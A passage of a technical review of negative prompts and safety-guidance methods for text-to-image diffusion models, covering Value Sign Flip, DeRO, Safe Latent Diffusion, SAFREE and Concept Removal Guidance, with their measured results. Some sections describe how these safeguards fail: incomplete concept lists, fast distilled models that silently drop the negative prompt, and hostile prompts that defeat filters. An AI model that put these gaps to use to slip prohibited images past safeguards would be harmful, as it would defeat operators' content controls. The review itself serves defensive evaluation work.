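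Tests of negative prompts usually skip the step of splitting a sentence into a positive and a negative prompt. Guo and Du had a language model write their test prompts as ready-made pairs, so their results don't include mistakes from that step.

Splitting the sentence can also lose the scope of the negation. If the user asks for "a woman in a red coat next to a car that isn't red" and "red" goes in the negative prompt, the sampler pushes against red everywhere, including the coat. "Red car" is more specific, but it also pushes against cars, which the user wants. "No weapons" avoids this problem because it applies to the whole picture, but a rule against photorealistic gore does not, because the push would also affect harmless photorealistic images.

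### When a negative prompt takes effect

The sampler applies the same formula at every step, but a negative prompt can't remove an object that hasn't begun to form. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the cross-attention maps of individual words over a 30-step run of Stable Diffusion 2. The map for "glasses" settled on a woman's head within the first four steps when the word was in the positive prompt, but didn't reach the right place until the eighth step when it was the negative prompt.

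The delay comes from running the network separately on each prompt. The run with "glasses" gets information about where the woman will be only from the noisy image that both runs share, so "glasses" can't match her face until it starts to form in that image.

Ban and colleagues also measured the strength of the negative word's map relative to that of the most closely related word in the positive prompt, such as "woman" when the negative word was "glasses". They averaged the results over ten random starting points for each prompt pair. For nouns, the relative strength peaked at the fifth step and then fell as the object disappeared. For adjectives such as "ugly", it levelled off around the tenth step, when the thing the adjective describes had formed.

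Their explanation is that the negative run predicts an object in the same place as the positive run, and subtracting the negative estimate cancels the object out. In one successful example, the map for a potted plant reached the right spot between steps 4 and 7. In a failed one, it arrived only at step 8, when the object was nearly complete. These few examples are consistent with cancellation but don't rule out other explanations.

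A negative prompt can even introduce the thing it names, which Ban and colleagues call reverse activation. When they applied "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps, glasses appeared on a person who had none without the negative prompt. For example, subtracting a faint tower from an even sky leaves a tower-shaped mark, much as adding one would, and the network then turns the mark into a real tower because it has learned what pictures look like. The negative prompt keeps suppressing the tower while it stays on, but if it is switched off early, the tower keeps developing because the noise estimates change little from one step to the next.

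Ban and colleagues checked part of this explanation on five prompt pairs and found that the negative prompt increased the object's share of the positive prompt's noise estimate. But in normal use the negative prompt stays active until generation ends, so reverse activation is unlikely to explain many ordinary failures.

The delay suggests starting the negative prompt later. In one example from Ban and colleagues, a negative prompt that began at the first step needed about ten steps to remove the object, while one that began at the sixth needed about four. After step 11 it was too late. They therefore applied the negative prompt during steps 5 to 15 and tested this on 1,000 captions from each of six datasets. For each caption, they generated an image, had GPT-4V list the objects in it, and generated the image again with one of those objects as the negative prompt. Because the object was in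 the original image, this measures suppression directly.

| When the negative prompt is on | Object removed, according to GPT-4V | Object removed, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 steps | 63% | 80% |
| Steps 5 to 15 | 54% | 65% |

The original table's caption reverses these figures, but the ratios printed beside them and the accompanying text support this reading. The shorter period therefore removed fewer objects, but it preserved more of the original picture. GPT-4V judged its images closer to the original than the all-steps images in 83% of comparisons, and people did so in 88%.

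The best timing therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to remove a lamp from an otherwise good picture should wait until about step 5. A service that has to keep weapons out should apply the negative prompt at every step, since a changed background matters much less than a missed weapon. Even then, the object still appeared in 20% to 37% of cases, which is far too often for a safety rule to rely on the negative prompt alone.

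### Pushes that are too weak or too strong

Raising the guidance scale w strengthens the exclusion, but it also makes the image follow the positive prompt more strongly. With w at 7.5, the sampler multiplies the positive estimate by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the negative one. A very large w also produces extreme values, like the −2.85 in the example, far from all three original estimates. When this happens across an image, the colours become oversaturated and shapes can distort.

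A negative prompt can also damage parts of the image that the user wanted to keep. Early steps settle the layout, so a negative prompt applied then can move or replace the background, as Ban and colleagues found. The risk is greater when the unwanted thing is closely tied to the wanted one. For example, a negative prompt of "wheels" works against the word "bicycle" in the main prompt, which makes wheels more likely. A negative prompt strong enough to remove the wheels may therefore spoil the rest of the bicycle.

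### Fast models that ignore the field

Many newer generators produce an image in one to eight steps because they were trained, through distillation, to reproduce what a slower model does in many. These models normally run without classifier-free guidance, which is equivalent to setting w to 1. The factor w − 1 is then zero, so the negative prompt drops out of the formula and has no effect. FLUX.1-dev also lacks this kind of guidance, even though it takes 25 steps, so the number of steps doesn't reliably show whether a negative prompt will work.

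An operator who relies on "nudity" in the negative-prompt field could therefore lose the exclusion by switching to a faster version of the same model. Unless the software gave a warning, nothing would look wrong until a forbidden image appeared.

Turning guidance back on doesn't solve the problem. Guo and Du tried it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with four sampling steps and a guidance scale of 2.8, asking for a Canadian winter landscape with "lake" as the negative prompt. The lake stayed and the trees became badly oversaturated.

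*Normalized Attention Guidance* (Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) explains why subtracting the negative prompt's estimate works in slow models but fails in fast ones. A slow model changes the image only a little at each step, so the positive and negative estimates describe similar pictures and their difference isolates the unwanted thing. A fast model goes most of the way to a finished picture in one step, so the two prompts lead to very different pictures. Subtracting a picture of a lake from a picture of a snowy forest with a lake doesn't remove the lake from the forest, because the lake isn't in the same place in both.

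### Normalized Attention Guidance

Chen and colleagues moved the subtraction inside the network, to the attention layers. Their method, Normalized Attention Guidance, computes the vector that each image region receives once with the positive prompt, giving Z⁺, and once with the negative prompt, giving Z⁻. It then exaggerates the difference, as classifier-free guidance does:

$$\tilde{Z}=Z^{+}+\phi\,(Z^{+}-Z^{-})$$

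The strength φ can make the new vector much larger than anything the network met in training, which would ruin the image. To prevent this, the method adds up the absolute values of the vector's entries and compares the total with that of Z⁺. If the ratio R is above a limit τ, it shrinks the vector until the ratio equals τ:

$$\hat{Z}=\frac{\min(R,\tau)}{R}\,\tilde{Z}$$

Finally, it mixes the result with the original vector:

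$$Z^{\text{NAG}}=\alpha\,\hat{Z}+(1-\alpha)\,Z^{+}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that Z⁺ = (1, 1) and Z⁻ = (3, 0), where the first entry stands for glasses and the second for a face. The method's default settings for FLUX are φ = 4, τ = 2.5 and α = 0.25.

| Step | Glasses | Face |
|---|---|---|
| Positive prompt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After exaggerating the difference | −7.00 | 5.00 |
| After shrinking | −2.92 | 2.08 |
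| After mixing with the original | 0.02 | 1.27 |

The glasses entry falls to near zero, and the face entry stays close to its original value. An earlier method, NASA, subtracts a multiple of Z⁻ without such limits. On the four-step model FLUX.1-schnell, NASA produced unnatural textures and broken images even at low strength.

Chen and colleagues report better images from every fast model they tested. They used "Low resolution, blurry" as the negative prompt throughout, so their main scores mostly measure image quality and provide little evidence about removing objects.

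A smaller user study is more relevant. Participants compared the method with NASA on 16 prompt pairs, such as a photo of a pet without a cat or a landscape without trees, and Chen and colleagues asked them to consider both prompts. The share who thought the new method matched the prompts better was 46 percentage points higher than the share who preferred NASA. But these exclusions are easy, because a generator can satisfy "a pet" without a cat by drawing a dog.

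Chen and colleagues show cases where the method failed to remove the unwanted concept, and very high strengths still caused distortion and oversaturation. The method also takes extra time per step, ranging from 12% on the video model Wan 2.1 to 87% on FLUX.

Their results on timing look different from those of Ban and colleagues. The effect was greatest in the early steps, and using the method for only the first quarter of the steps preserved most of the benefit. On the 25-step model SDXL, this raised the prompt-matching score from 31.9 to 32.5, compared with 32.7 when the method was used throughout. But blurriness affects the whole image, so suppressing it doesn't depend on an object having already appeared in a particular place. A few-step model also does in its first step much of what Stable Diffusion 2 does over many steps. These results therefore don't show that a service can safely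 stop suppressing weapons after the early steps.

### Value Sign Flip

Normalized Attention Guidance applies the negative prompt with the same strength φ in every region of the image. If the negative prompt is "umbrella", it would make more sense to apply it strongly above people's heads and hardly at all on the pavement. Guo and Du's method, Value Sign Flip, varies the strength in this way.

Attention weights can't be negative, so Value Sign Flip makes the values negative instead. It places the keys of the positive and negative prompts in one list, does the same with their values, and reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values:

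$$Z^{\text{VSF}}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{+},K^{-}]^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V^{+},-\alpha V^{-}]$$

The keys keep their normal sign, so a region that is starting to look like an umbrella still matches the word "umbrella". But the region now receives the reverse of the umbrella's content. Guo and Du compare this to noise-cancelling headphones, which play an inverted sound wave.

They prove that the formula is the same as

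$$Z^{\text{VSF}}=W Z^{+}-\alpha\,(1-W)\,Z^{-}$$

where W is the share of a region's attention that goes to the positive prompt. As an invented example, take α = 3.3. For a region above someone's head that gives 40% of its attention to "umbrella", the method subtracts 1.32 times the umbrella vector. For a patch of pavement that gives it 5%, the factor is only 0.165. Guo and Du's attention maps show this pattern, with the strongest attention to "umbrella" in places where an umbrella appeared without the method.

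Flipping the sign of the whole text embedding is simpler but had almost no effect. It reverses the keys as well as the values, so the push probably applies to the regions least like an umbrella.

In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, text and image tokens share the same attention layers, so the flipped values would also reach the positive prompt and the negative prompt itself. Guo and Du therefore keep two copies of the negative prompt. One stays normal and is updated from layer to layer, and the other has flipped values that only the image tokens can attend to. Without this separation, images followed the positive prompt much less well as the exclusion became stronger.

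Guo and Du's test set, NegGenBench, has 200 prompt pairs in which the negative prompt usually names an essential part of the thing requested, such as the wheels of a bicycle. Some positive prompts hint at the absence with words like "empty". Guo and Du generated two images per pair and used the multimodal model Llama 4 Maverick to check whether each image showed the requested thing and whether it left out the forbidden part.

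| Method | Shows the requested thing | Leaves out the forbidden part | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative guidance | 99.0% | 19.5% | 0.968 |
| Normalized Attention Guidance, default settings | 99.3% | 22.0% | 0.968 |
| Normalized Attention Guidance, stronger settings | 97.5% | 32.0% | 0.901 |
| NASA | 97.0% | 38.0% | 0.867 |
| Value Sign Flip, tuned for quality | 98.0% | 42.0% | 0.986 |
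| Value Sign Flip, tuned for exclusion | 87.0% | 54.5% | 0.952 |
| Classifier-free guidance in a 28-step model | 100.0% | 30.0% | 0.956 |

The first row gives results without negative guidance, a baseline that many other tests lack. About a fifth of those images left out the forbidden part anyway, so Value Sign Flip raised that share by at most 35 percentage points. At its strongest setting, it also left the requested thing out of 13% of images.

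Guo and Du chose the settings for both methods themselves, which could favour their own, Value Sign Flip. They also tested random settings, 287 for Normalized Attention Guidance and 66 for Value Sign Flip. Value Sign Flip kept its other two scores above 0.9 until the exclusion rate reached about 60%. With Normalized Attention Guidance, image quality fell to nearly 0.6 before the rate reached 50%. Value Sign Flip's advantage therefore doesn't depend on one particular choice of settings.

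The exact rates are less certain. The automatic judge agreed with human labels 85% of the time on whether the forbidden part was gone, and those labels cover only 20 images per method. According to the human labels, the quality setting of Value Sign Flip succeeded on 11 of its 20 images, the stronger setting of Normalized Attention Guidance on 5, and NASA on 3.

Value Sign Flip can't simply replace classifier-free guidance in slower models, because it only removes content and doesn't improve the image as guidance does. It can also remove more than the user names. Guo and Du used it to remove van Gogh's style from a picture of a starry night, and the town below the sky disappeared along with the brushwork. They present this as a success, since the town is part of his famous painting, but it would be a side effect for someone who only objected to the style.

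### Editing the text before generation

DeRO, a method from Park, Singh and colleagues, changes the text embedding instead of the sampling. It accepts a negated prompt such as "a bakery with no bread" and tries to remove the concept of bread from the prompt's embedding before the embedding reaches the generator.

DeRO first has a language model write two sets of helper prompts. One set describes scenes full of the unwanted thing, such as a counter stacked with loaves. The other describes the wanted scene in positive words, such as a bakery with clean, empty shelves. The language model's instructions name the unwanted thing, so DeRO also depends on someone extracting it from the sentence.

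The text encoder turns both sets into vectors. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then finds the main direction along which the vectors in each set vary. Call the direction from the wanted scenes S and the one from the unwanted scenes B. Projecting a vector onto a direction keeps only the part that lies along it. Writing P_S and P_B for the two projections, and I for leaving a vector unchanged, DeRO replaces the prompt's embedding x with

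$$\hat{x}=(I-P_B)\,P_S\,x+P_S\,(I-P_B)\,x$$

The first term keeps the part of x along S and then removes whatever lies along B. The second term applies the same steps in the opposite order, which is meant to restore scene and style details that the first loses.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. S points along (1, 0) and B along (0.6, 0.8), so they overlap, as "bakery" and "bread" do. The prompt's embedding is (1, 1). Unlike DeRO, the example doesn't measure each projection from the average of its set.

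| Embedding | Vector | Amount along S (bakery) | Amount along B (bread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Bread direction removed | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| DeRO | (0.80, −0.48) | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Simply removing B takes away all of the bread but also most of the bakery. DeRO keeps 80% of the bakery and leaves only a little bread.

Park, Singh and colleagues compared DeRO with unmodified generators on their 480 prompts. The average TIFA score rose from 0.460 to 0.595 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 0.512 to 0.610 for Stable Diffusion 3, and from 0.661 to 0.842 for FLUX.1. With Normalized Attention Guidance, FLUX.1 scored 0.826, so the two methods were close. These averages give equal weight to six negating words, and the results for individual words vary widely:

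| Word in the prompt | FLUX.1 | With Normalized Attention Guidance | With DeRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| "missing" | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.765 |
| "empty" | 0.450 | 0.820 | 0.951 |
| "nothing" | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.868 |
| "nobody" | 0.805 | 0.820 | 1.000 |
| "without" | 0.250 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| "no" | 0.762 | 0.942 | 0.802 |

DeRO's small overall lead comes from "empty" and "nobody". Normalized Attention Guidance scored much higher than DeRO on "no", the usual word in an exclusion rule. Both methods raised the score for "without" from 0.250 to 0.667, still well below their scores for "no". On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DeRO raised the score for "without" from 0.166 to 0.458 and for "no" from 0.722 to 0.812. On Stable Diffusion 3, it slightly lowered the score for "no". Some of this spread may again come from the different scenes.

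In a study with 32 participants, they chose DeRO's images as the best match for the object prompts 54% of the time, compared with 35% for Normalized Attention Guidance and 12% for the unmodified generator. The automatic scores are harder to interpret because, in a separate experiment on the parts of the method, FLUX.1 with the full version of DeRO scored 0.556, below the unmodified FLUX.1 in the main results. Park, Singh and colleagues don't explain the difference when they describe that experiment, so only scores from the same experiment are comparable.

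It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the projections. DeRO works best with a single direction for each set. Taken literally, the formulas then keep only two numbers from each vector of the original prompt, its amounts along S and B, and everything else comes from the helper prompts. The generator may therefore be responding mainly to the language model's description of a bakery with empty shelves. The main experiments don't test this by giving the generator that description as an ordinary prompt. The helper prompts clearly matter, since carelessly written and randomly chosen ones lowered the score from 0.650 to 0.526 in another experiment.

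### Systems with and without a negative-prompt field

Anyone who runs an open model can use negative prompts by choosing software with a field for them, as long as the model uses guidance or the software supports a substitute for it. Guo and Du published Value Sign Flip as an add-on for ComfyUI, an interface for running such models. Users of a hosted service can use only the controls the company offers. GPT-4o's image generator has no negative-prompt field, so Guo and Du added "but with no" and the name of the forbidden part to its prompts.

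GPT-4o did better on NegGenBench than every method with a separate negative prompt. It left out the forbidden part in 70.5% of images and still drew the requested thing in 97.8%. Nano Banana, a Google model that also uses a language model to generate images, left out the forbidden part in 49.8%. GPT-4o's lead may come partly from prompt rewriting.

Guo and Du tested both ways of writing an exclusion on Qwen-Image. The model left out the forbidden part in 19.0% of images when they used the negative-prompt field and in 10.0% when they wrote the negation into the prompt. The field worked better, but it still failed about four times out of five on these difficult prompts.

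Another option is to let the unwanted thing appear and remove it afterwards. Guo and Du generated images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and then told an editing model, FLUX.1 Kontext, to "remove" the forbidden part. This succeeded in 48.8% of cases, a rate between those of the two Value Sign Flip settings, but took about 55 seconds per image instead of 3.

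## Lists of unsafe concepts used to steer generation

A negative prompt normally applies to one picture. In safety guidance, an operator writes a single list of unsafe concepts, and the sampler steers every picture away from them. As in any negative prompt, the list names the unwanted content in positive words, so the rule "nothing sexual or violent" might become "nudity, sexual acts, blood, weapons". The list has to cover everything the rule is meant to exclude, and the steering has to leave other pictures unchanged.

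### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced safety guidance in *Safe Latent Diffusion* and tested it mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They modelled their list of unsafe concepts on the content policies of services such as DALL·E. Its 20 terms range from "nudity", "blood" and "weapons" to "humiliation" and "cruelty".

At each step the network estimates the noise three times, for the user's prompt, for an empty prompt and for the list. The sampler then adds one term, γ, to ordinary classifier-free guidance:

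$$\hat{e}=e(\text{empty})+w\,\bigl(e(\text{pos})-e(\text{empty})-\gamma\bigr)$$

$$\gamma=\mu\,\bigl(e(\text{list})-e(\text{empty})\bigr)$$

The factor μ controls how much of the list's contribution the sampler subtracts, separately for each number in the estimate:

$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\bigl(1,\;s\,|e(\text{pos})-e(\text{list})|\bigr) & \text{if } e(\text{pos})-e(\text{list})<\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

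Here s is the strength of the guidance and λ is the threshold for applying it. The published formula has "max" instead of "min", but the accompanying text describes 1 as an upper limit.

In an invented example, one number in the estimates is 0.30 for the empty prompt and 0.40 for the user's prompt, and w is 7.5. Ordinary guidance gives 1.05. If the list's value is 0.42, the prompt's value is 0.02 below it, which is under the threshold at every proposed setting. μ then reaches 1, and the result drops to 0.15. If the list's value is 0.35, the prompt's value is 0.05 above it. Only the maximum setting changes the result in that case, lowering it to 0.675.

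The threshold is a crude test of whether a picture is becoming unsafe. The guidance acts wherever the prompt's value isn't too far above the list's, even where it is far below and the two estimates clearly differ.

The three weaker settings take effect only after several steps, so that the picture's layout can form first. All but the weakest also carry over part of the push from earlier steps, which helps remove large unsafe areas. The table's last column gives the share of images that automatic classifiers flagged as unsafe.

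| Setting | Steps before it acts | Strength s | Threshold λ | Flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | – | 39% |
| The list as a negative prompt | – | – | – | 18% |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9% |

The weak setting usually removes splashes of blood but not severe injuries, and it may leave nudity in oil paintings. When a prompt would otherwise produce a nude, the medium setting might add a bikini, and the stronger settings might add something more like a dress. Schramowski and colleagues suggest choosing the setting to suit the audience, since an artist and a four-year-old need different limits.

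At the maximum setting, μ is 1 for most numbers and the formula becomes nearly the same as a negative prompt's. It differs only in starting from the empty prompt's estimate instead of the list's. This explains why the two often change pictures in similar ways, although the negative prompt left twice as many flagged images. Safety guidance also leaves the negative-prompt field free for the user.

### The I2P prompts

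The percentages in the table come from Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a test set of 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. Schramowski and colleagues found them by searching Lexica, a website that stores such prompts with their images, for 26 keywords in seven categories, including hate, self-harm and illegal activity. They generated ten images per prompt.

An automatic text scorer rated only 1.5% of these prompts as toxic, so a filter that looks for offensive words would have missed most of them. Stable Diffusion can also produce unsafe images that nobody asked for. When the researchers entered "Japanese body", more than 75% of the images showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. The strong setting lowered the figure for "Japanese body" to 12% and the average to about 9%.

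The classifiers also flag some harmless images. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that this happens about as often as the classifiers flag images made at the maximum setting, so most of that 9% may be false alarms. The flagged rates are 18% with a negative prompt and 9% at the maximum setting, but the true ratio of unsafe images could be more than two to one. The prompts came from searches for unsafe subjects, so the 39% rate for unguided images is weak evidence about everyday use.

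### Negative prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE compared

SAFREE (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies a list mainly to the text embedding. It finds the directions that the list's terms span and filters out parts of the prompt close to those directions, much as DeRO does for a single unwanted object. It also adjusts the text's influence during sampling.

A more recent test showed smaller benefits than the I2P tests did. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) uses prompts from CoPro, a dataset covering seven unsafe categories. A classifier flagged 22.3% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone, 17.0% with Safe Latent Diffusion added and 15.3% with SAFREE added. Steering reduced the share of flagged images by only roughly a quarter to a third. Different prompts and settings may explain much of the difference from the I2P results, and this test didn't include a plain negative prompt.

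Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared all three methods in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, but on harmless COCO captions, to measure how much damage the steering does. They set each method to suppress nudity and generated 3,000 images. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of the generated images with those of real photos, and lower is better. The CLIP score, where higher is better, should be fairly reliable here because these captions rarely contain negations.

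| Method | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.22 | 31.96 |
| Negative prompt | 24.83 | 31.01 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 24.32 | 31.29 |
| SAFREE | 28.39 | 30.27 |

All three methods made the images fit their captions slightly less well. SAFREE reduced the fit most, but the ranking varies across studies. In *Decoupled Safety Control*'s experiments, SAFREE barely changed FID, while Safe Latent Diffusion raised it from 25.0 to 36.5. Different settings probably explain much of the disagreement, so operators would have to measure these effects on their own systems.

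### Concept Removal Guidance

A fixed push can be too weak for prompts that strongly suggest something unsafe and needlessly strong for harmless ones. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, therefore estimate at each step how much of the unwanted concept is forming. Their measure, called concept presence, depends on this difference:

$$\|e(\text{pos})-e(\text{empty})\|^2-\|e(\text{pos})-e(\text{list})\|^2$$

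At each step, the method measures how much closer the estimate for the user's prompt is to the list's estimate than to the empty prompt's. It adds up these differences over the steps so far and gives extra weight to the current one, which serves as a forecast of the finished picture. If the total is below a threshold τ, the sampler leaves the estimate alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that brings the total down to τ, then enlarges that change, by a factor of 1.8 on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

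In a simplified example of a single step, with invented numbers, the empty prompt's estimate is (0, 0), the list's is (1, 0), and τ is 0.2. A harmless prompt with an estimate of (0.1, 0.8) has a presence of −0.8, which is below τ, so its estimate is left unchanged. A prompt with an estimate of (0.9, 0.5) has a presence of 0.8. Moving the estimate to (0.6, 0.5) would lower the presence to exactly 0.2, and multiplying that move by the factor of 1.8 brings the estimate to (0.36, 0.5). The second number stays the same because it is unrelated to the list.

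Safety guidance protects less well against prompts written to defeat it. Choi and colleagues measured nudity only with such prompts, in six test sets, and measured side effects with 1,000 ordinary COCO captions. Their FID compares the steered images with those the same model generates without steering, so it measures how much steering changes harmless images.

| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Images with nudity, range over six sets | FID on ordinary captions | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
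|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66–95% | – | 31.10 |
| Negative prompt | 17–45% | 51.7 | 30.49 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 51–89% | 62.6 | 29.31 |
| SAFREE | 28–61% | 55.8 | 31.11 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 1–16% | 36.1 | 30.85 |

Concept Removal Guidance did best on nudity and changed harmless pictures least. It takes 4.8 seconds per image, compared with 3.2 for a negative prompt, because the network makes an extra estimate at each step. A plain negative prompt beat even the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, the opposite of the I2P result.

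The choice of words explains part of the new method's lead. Choi and colleagues picked their seven nudity terms by checking which ones scored highest on images from two of the test sets. When they replaced these with eight terms suggested by the chatbot Grok, the nudity rate rose from 2.6% to 5.3% on one of those sets and from 16.4% to 27.1% on the other. It fell slightly on a third set, which they had not used to choose the terms, so the original list was probably somewhat fitted to the first two. SAFREE's nudity rates fell by 4 to 11 points when it used Choi and colleagues' list instead of its own.

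The threshold also doesn't remove the trade-off between safety and fidelity. Lowering τ from 45 to 0 reduced nudity on the hardest set from 21% to 8%, but raised FID on ordinary captions from 31 to 52, about the same as with a plain negative prompt.

### Decoupled Safety Control

*Decoupled Safety Control*, from October 2026, adds a controller to Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE. In those methods, the list defines what is unsafe, shapes the push away from it, and determines how long that push lasts. The controller instead sets the push's form and duration according to the state of the picture. At each step, it applies a full extra correction, a gentler one that protects the rest of the prompt, or none.

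The controller measures how well each possible correction matches the signs of unsafe content and how compatible it is with the prompt. It also measures the correction's cosine similarity to the direction that preserves the prompt's content. It rejects corrections with a similarity above 0.56 and those that fit the prompt too poorly, then picks the remaining one that best matches the signs of unsafe content. If none qualifies, the original method continues by itself.

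The gentler correction removes some of the overlap. If v is the full correction and h is the direction that preserves the prompt, it is

$$\tilde{u}=v-\gamma\,\frac{v\cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\,h,\qquad \gamma=\min\!\left(1,\frac{\text{overlap}}{0.56}\right)$$

This γ is a simple fraction, unrelated to the γ in Safe Latent Diffusion. With the invented values v = (2, 1) and h = (0, 1), the overlap is 0.45 and γ is about 0.80. The result is (2, 0.2), which keeps little of the part that would disturb the prompt's content.

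The controller then scales the correction to roughly the size of the original method's push. It starts to fade the correction out after 72% of the steps. In a 50-step run, the correction is at half strength by step 43 and stays at 15% for the last few steps. Fading it late should do little harm if objects form early, as they did in Ban and colleagues' experiments.

On CoPro, the controller reduced the share of flagged images from 17.0% to 13.1% with Safe Latent Diffusion and from 15.3% to 8.8% with SAFREE. Human annotators found a similar improvement with Safe Latent Diffusion, from 18.3% to 11.9%, but a much smaller one with SAFREE, from 13.0% to 10.7%. The gains were larger on one set of prompts written to defeat safeguards, where the nudity rate fell from 88% to 17% with Safe Latent Diffusion and from 60% to 17% with SAFREE.

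Adding the controller slightly reduced fidelity to the prompt. On ordinary captions, the CLIP score fell from 29.28 to 28.65 with Safe Latent Diffusion and from 30.98 to 30.36 with SAFREE. FID improved, and with SAFREE it was better than for the unmodified model (20.95 against 25.04). There is no obvious reason why a safety method would make harmless pictures more realistic than the original model does, so small differences in FID are weak evidence about quality. The controller adds about 0.16 seconds to SAFREE's 4.9 seconds per image.

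### Newer generators

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Choi and colleagues also tested SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. On Stable Diffusion 3, their method cut nudity under hostile prompts to 2% to 9%, compared with 9% to 20% for a negative prompt and 49% to 68% without steering. But its advantage on harmless pictures disappeared, with an FID of 35.5 against 35.8 for the negative prompt on Stable Diffusion 3, and 44.8 for both on SDXL. The method also needed new settings for each model, including a weight on the forecast that was 64 times larger for Stable Diffusion 3.

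*Decoupled Safety Control* reports a similar reduction on Stable Diffusion 3, from 27.8% to 3.8% when combined with SAFREE, but with only 79 prompts.

Na and colleagues tested their own method on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. It adjusts the text embedding during sampling according to a safety score for the predicted final image. For violence, the score is the negative of CLIP's similarity between that image and a text about violence, so a more violent image scores lower. With hostile prompts, the share of safe images on FLUX rose from 11% to 70% at the strongest of the three reported settings, and results on Stable Diffusion 3 were similar. Almost a third of the images were still violent, and the method had changed the images considerably.

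FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 both date from 2024. None of these experiments covers FLUX.2, Qwen-Image or generators that work inside a language model, such as GPT-4o's.

Guidance can also lose its effect on models edited to remove a concept, because it relies on what the model has learned about the concept to steer away from it. Filtering the training data doesn't necessarily remove enough to cause this problem. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 had removed sexual images from its training data, yet safety guidance still lowered the share of flagged images on I2P's sexual prompts from 29% to 5%.

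### Incomplete lists

A list has little effect on unsafe content it doesn't name. Choi and colleagues ran their method with a violence list ("bleeding", "blood", "gun", "weapon" and "wounded") and measured violence and nudity in the resulting images. The share of violent images fell from at least 96% to between 25% and 30%. The share with nudity hardly changed on two of three test sets and fell only from 66% to 59% on the third. The nudity list had similarly little effect on violence, which stayed at 87% or more.

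Using both lists worked for both subjects, but it increased the time per image from 4.8 to 6.4 seconds and worsened FID on ordinary captions from 36 with the nudity list alone to 43. An operator with a dozen prohibited subjects could put them all in one list, as Schramowski and colleagues did, but Choi and colleagues didn't test whether a long mixed list protects as well as separate short ones.

Some rules don't translate into an obvious list of concepts. "Nothing degrading" could cover a cruel caricature, a person forced to kneel, or an ordinary portrait combined with an insulting sign. These pictures share no visible feature, and kneeling also appears in harmless pictures, such as one of a person gardening. Adding the word "degrading" to the list steers generation away from whatever the model associates with that word, which may be only a small part of what the rule's author meant. Schramowski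 and colleagues' list includes "humiliation", and flagged images became less common in I2P's hate and harassment categories, but that doesn't show that the model can recognise humiliation in an unfamiliar form.

Violence is easier to see than degradation, but it also takes many forms. Violence had the highest share of flagged images of any category, at 14% on I2P with the maximum setting and 14.6% on CoPro with SAFREE and the new controller.

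### Excessive suppression

Words on the list also describe harmless pictures. "Blood" fits a poster for blood donors, "weapons" a display in a military museum, and "nudity" an anatomy lesson or a Renaissance painting. Steering away from these concepts suppresses permitted uses along with prohibited ones. Thresholds help when a picture has nothing to do with the list, but a picture of a museum's swords does contain weapons, so even a method that detects them correctly will suppress them.

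The quality tests probably underestimate this problem, because few of COCO's everyday scenes look like anything on a nudity or violence list. A fairer test would use permitted pictures that resemble prohibited ones, such as medical drawings for a nudity list.

The closest thing to such a test concerns artistic style. Choi and colleagues suppressed van Gogh's style and asked 30 people which of five painters' styles each image imitated. People recognised van Gogh in 84% of the relevant images without steering and in 26% with it, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. They recognised the other four painters about as often as before. This is encouraging, but telling van Gogh's style from Andy Warhol's is much easier than telling a museum sword from a threatening one.

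### Who controls the sampler

Safety guidance is part of the sampling software, so a company that hosts a generator can apply it to every request, but someone who downloads an open model can leave it out. Operators can also switch protections off. Schramowski and colleagues found that Lexica's image generator apparently produced pictures that Stable Diffusion's standard safety checker would have withheld. Moving to a fast model that runs without classifier-free guidance also disables safety guidance, as it does ordinary negative prompts, unless the operator replaces it.

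Another option is to build the exclusion into the model's weights. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) averages the CLIP-style embeddings of a set of safe descriptions and those of a set of unsafe ones, and uses the difference between the two averages as a safety direction. During further training, the generator draws several images for each prompt. If the prompt is unsafe, the training program shifts the prompt's embedding along the safety direction and rewards images that match the shifted embedding. The safe descriptions presumably have to be phrased positively, such as "a fully clothed person", because affirmation bias would place "no nudity" close to "nudity".

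Kumar and colleagues report that inappropriate images fell from 48.9% to 18.1%, and that the model became better at drawing the objects and arrangements a prompt asks for. For most versions of the model, the unsafe training prompts covered only nudity, yet other kinds of harmful content also declined, unlike in Choi and colleagues' experiment with separate lists. To prohibit something new, an operator has to retrain the model, whereas safety guidance only requires adding a word to the list.

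## Exclusion rules given to a language model that writes the prompt

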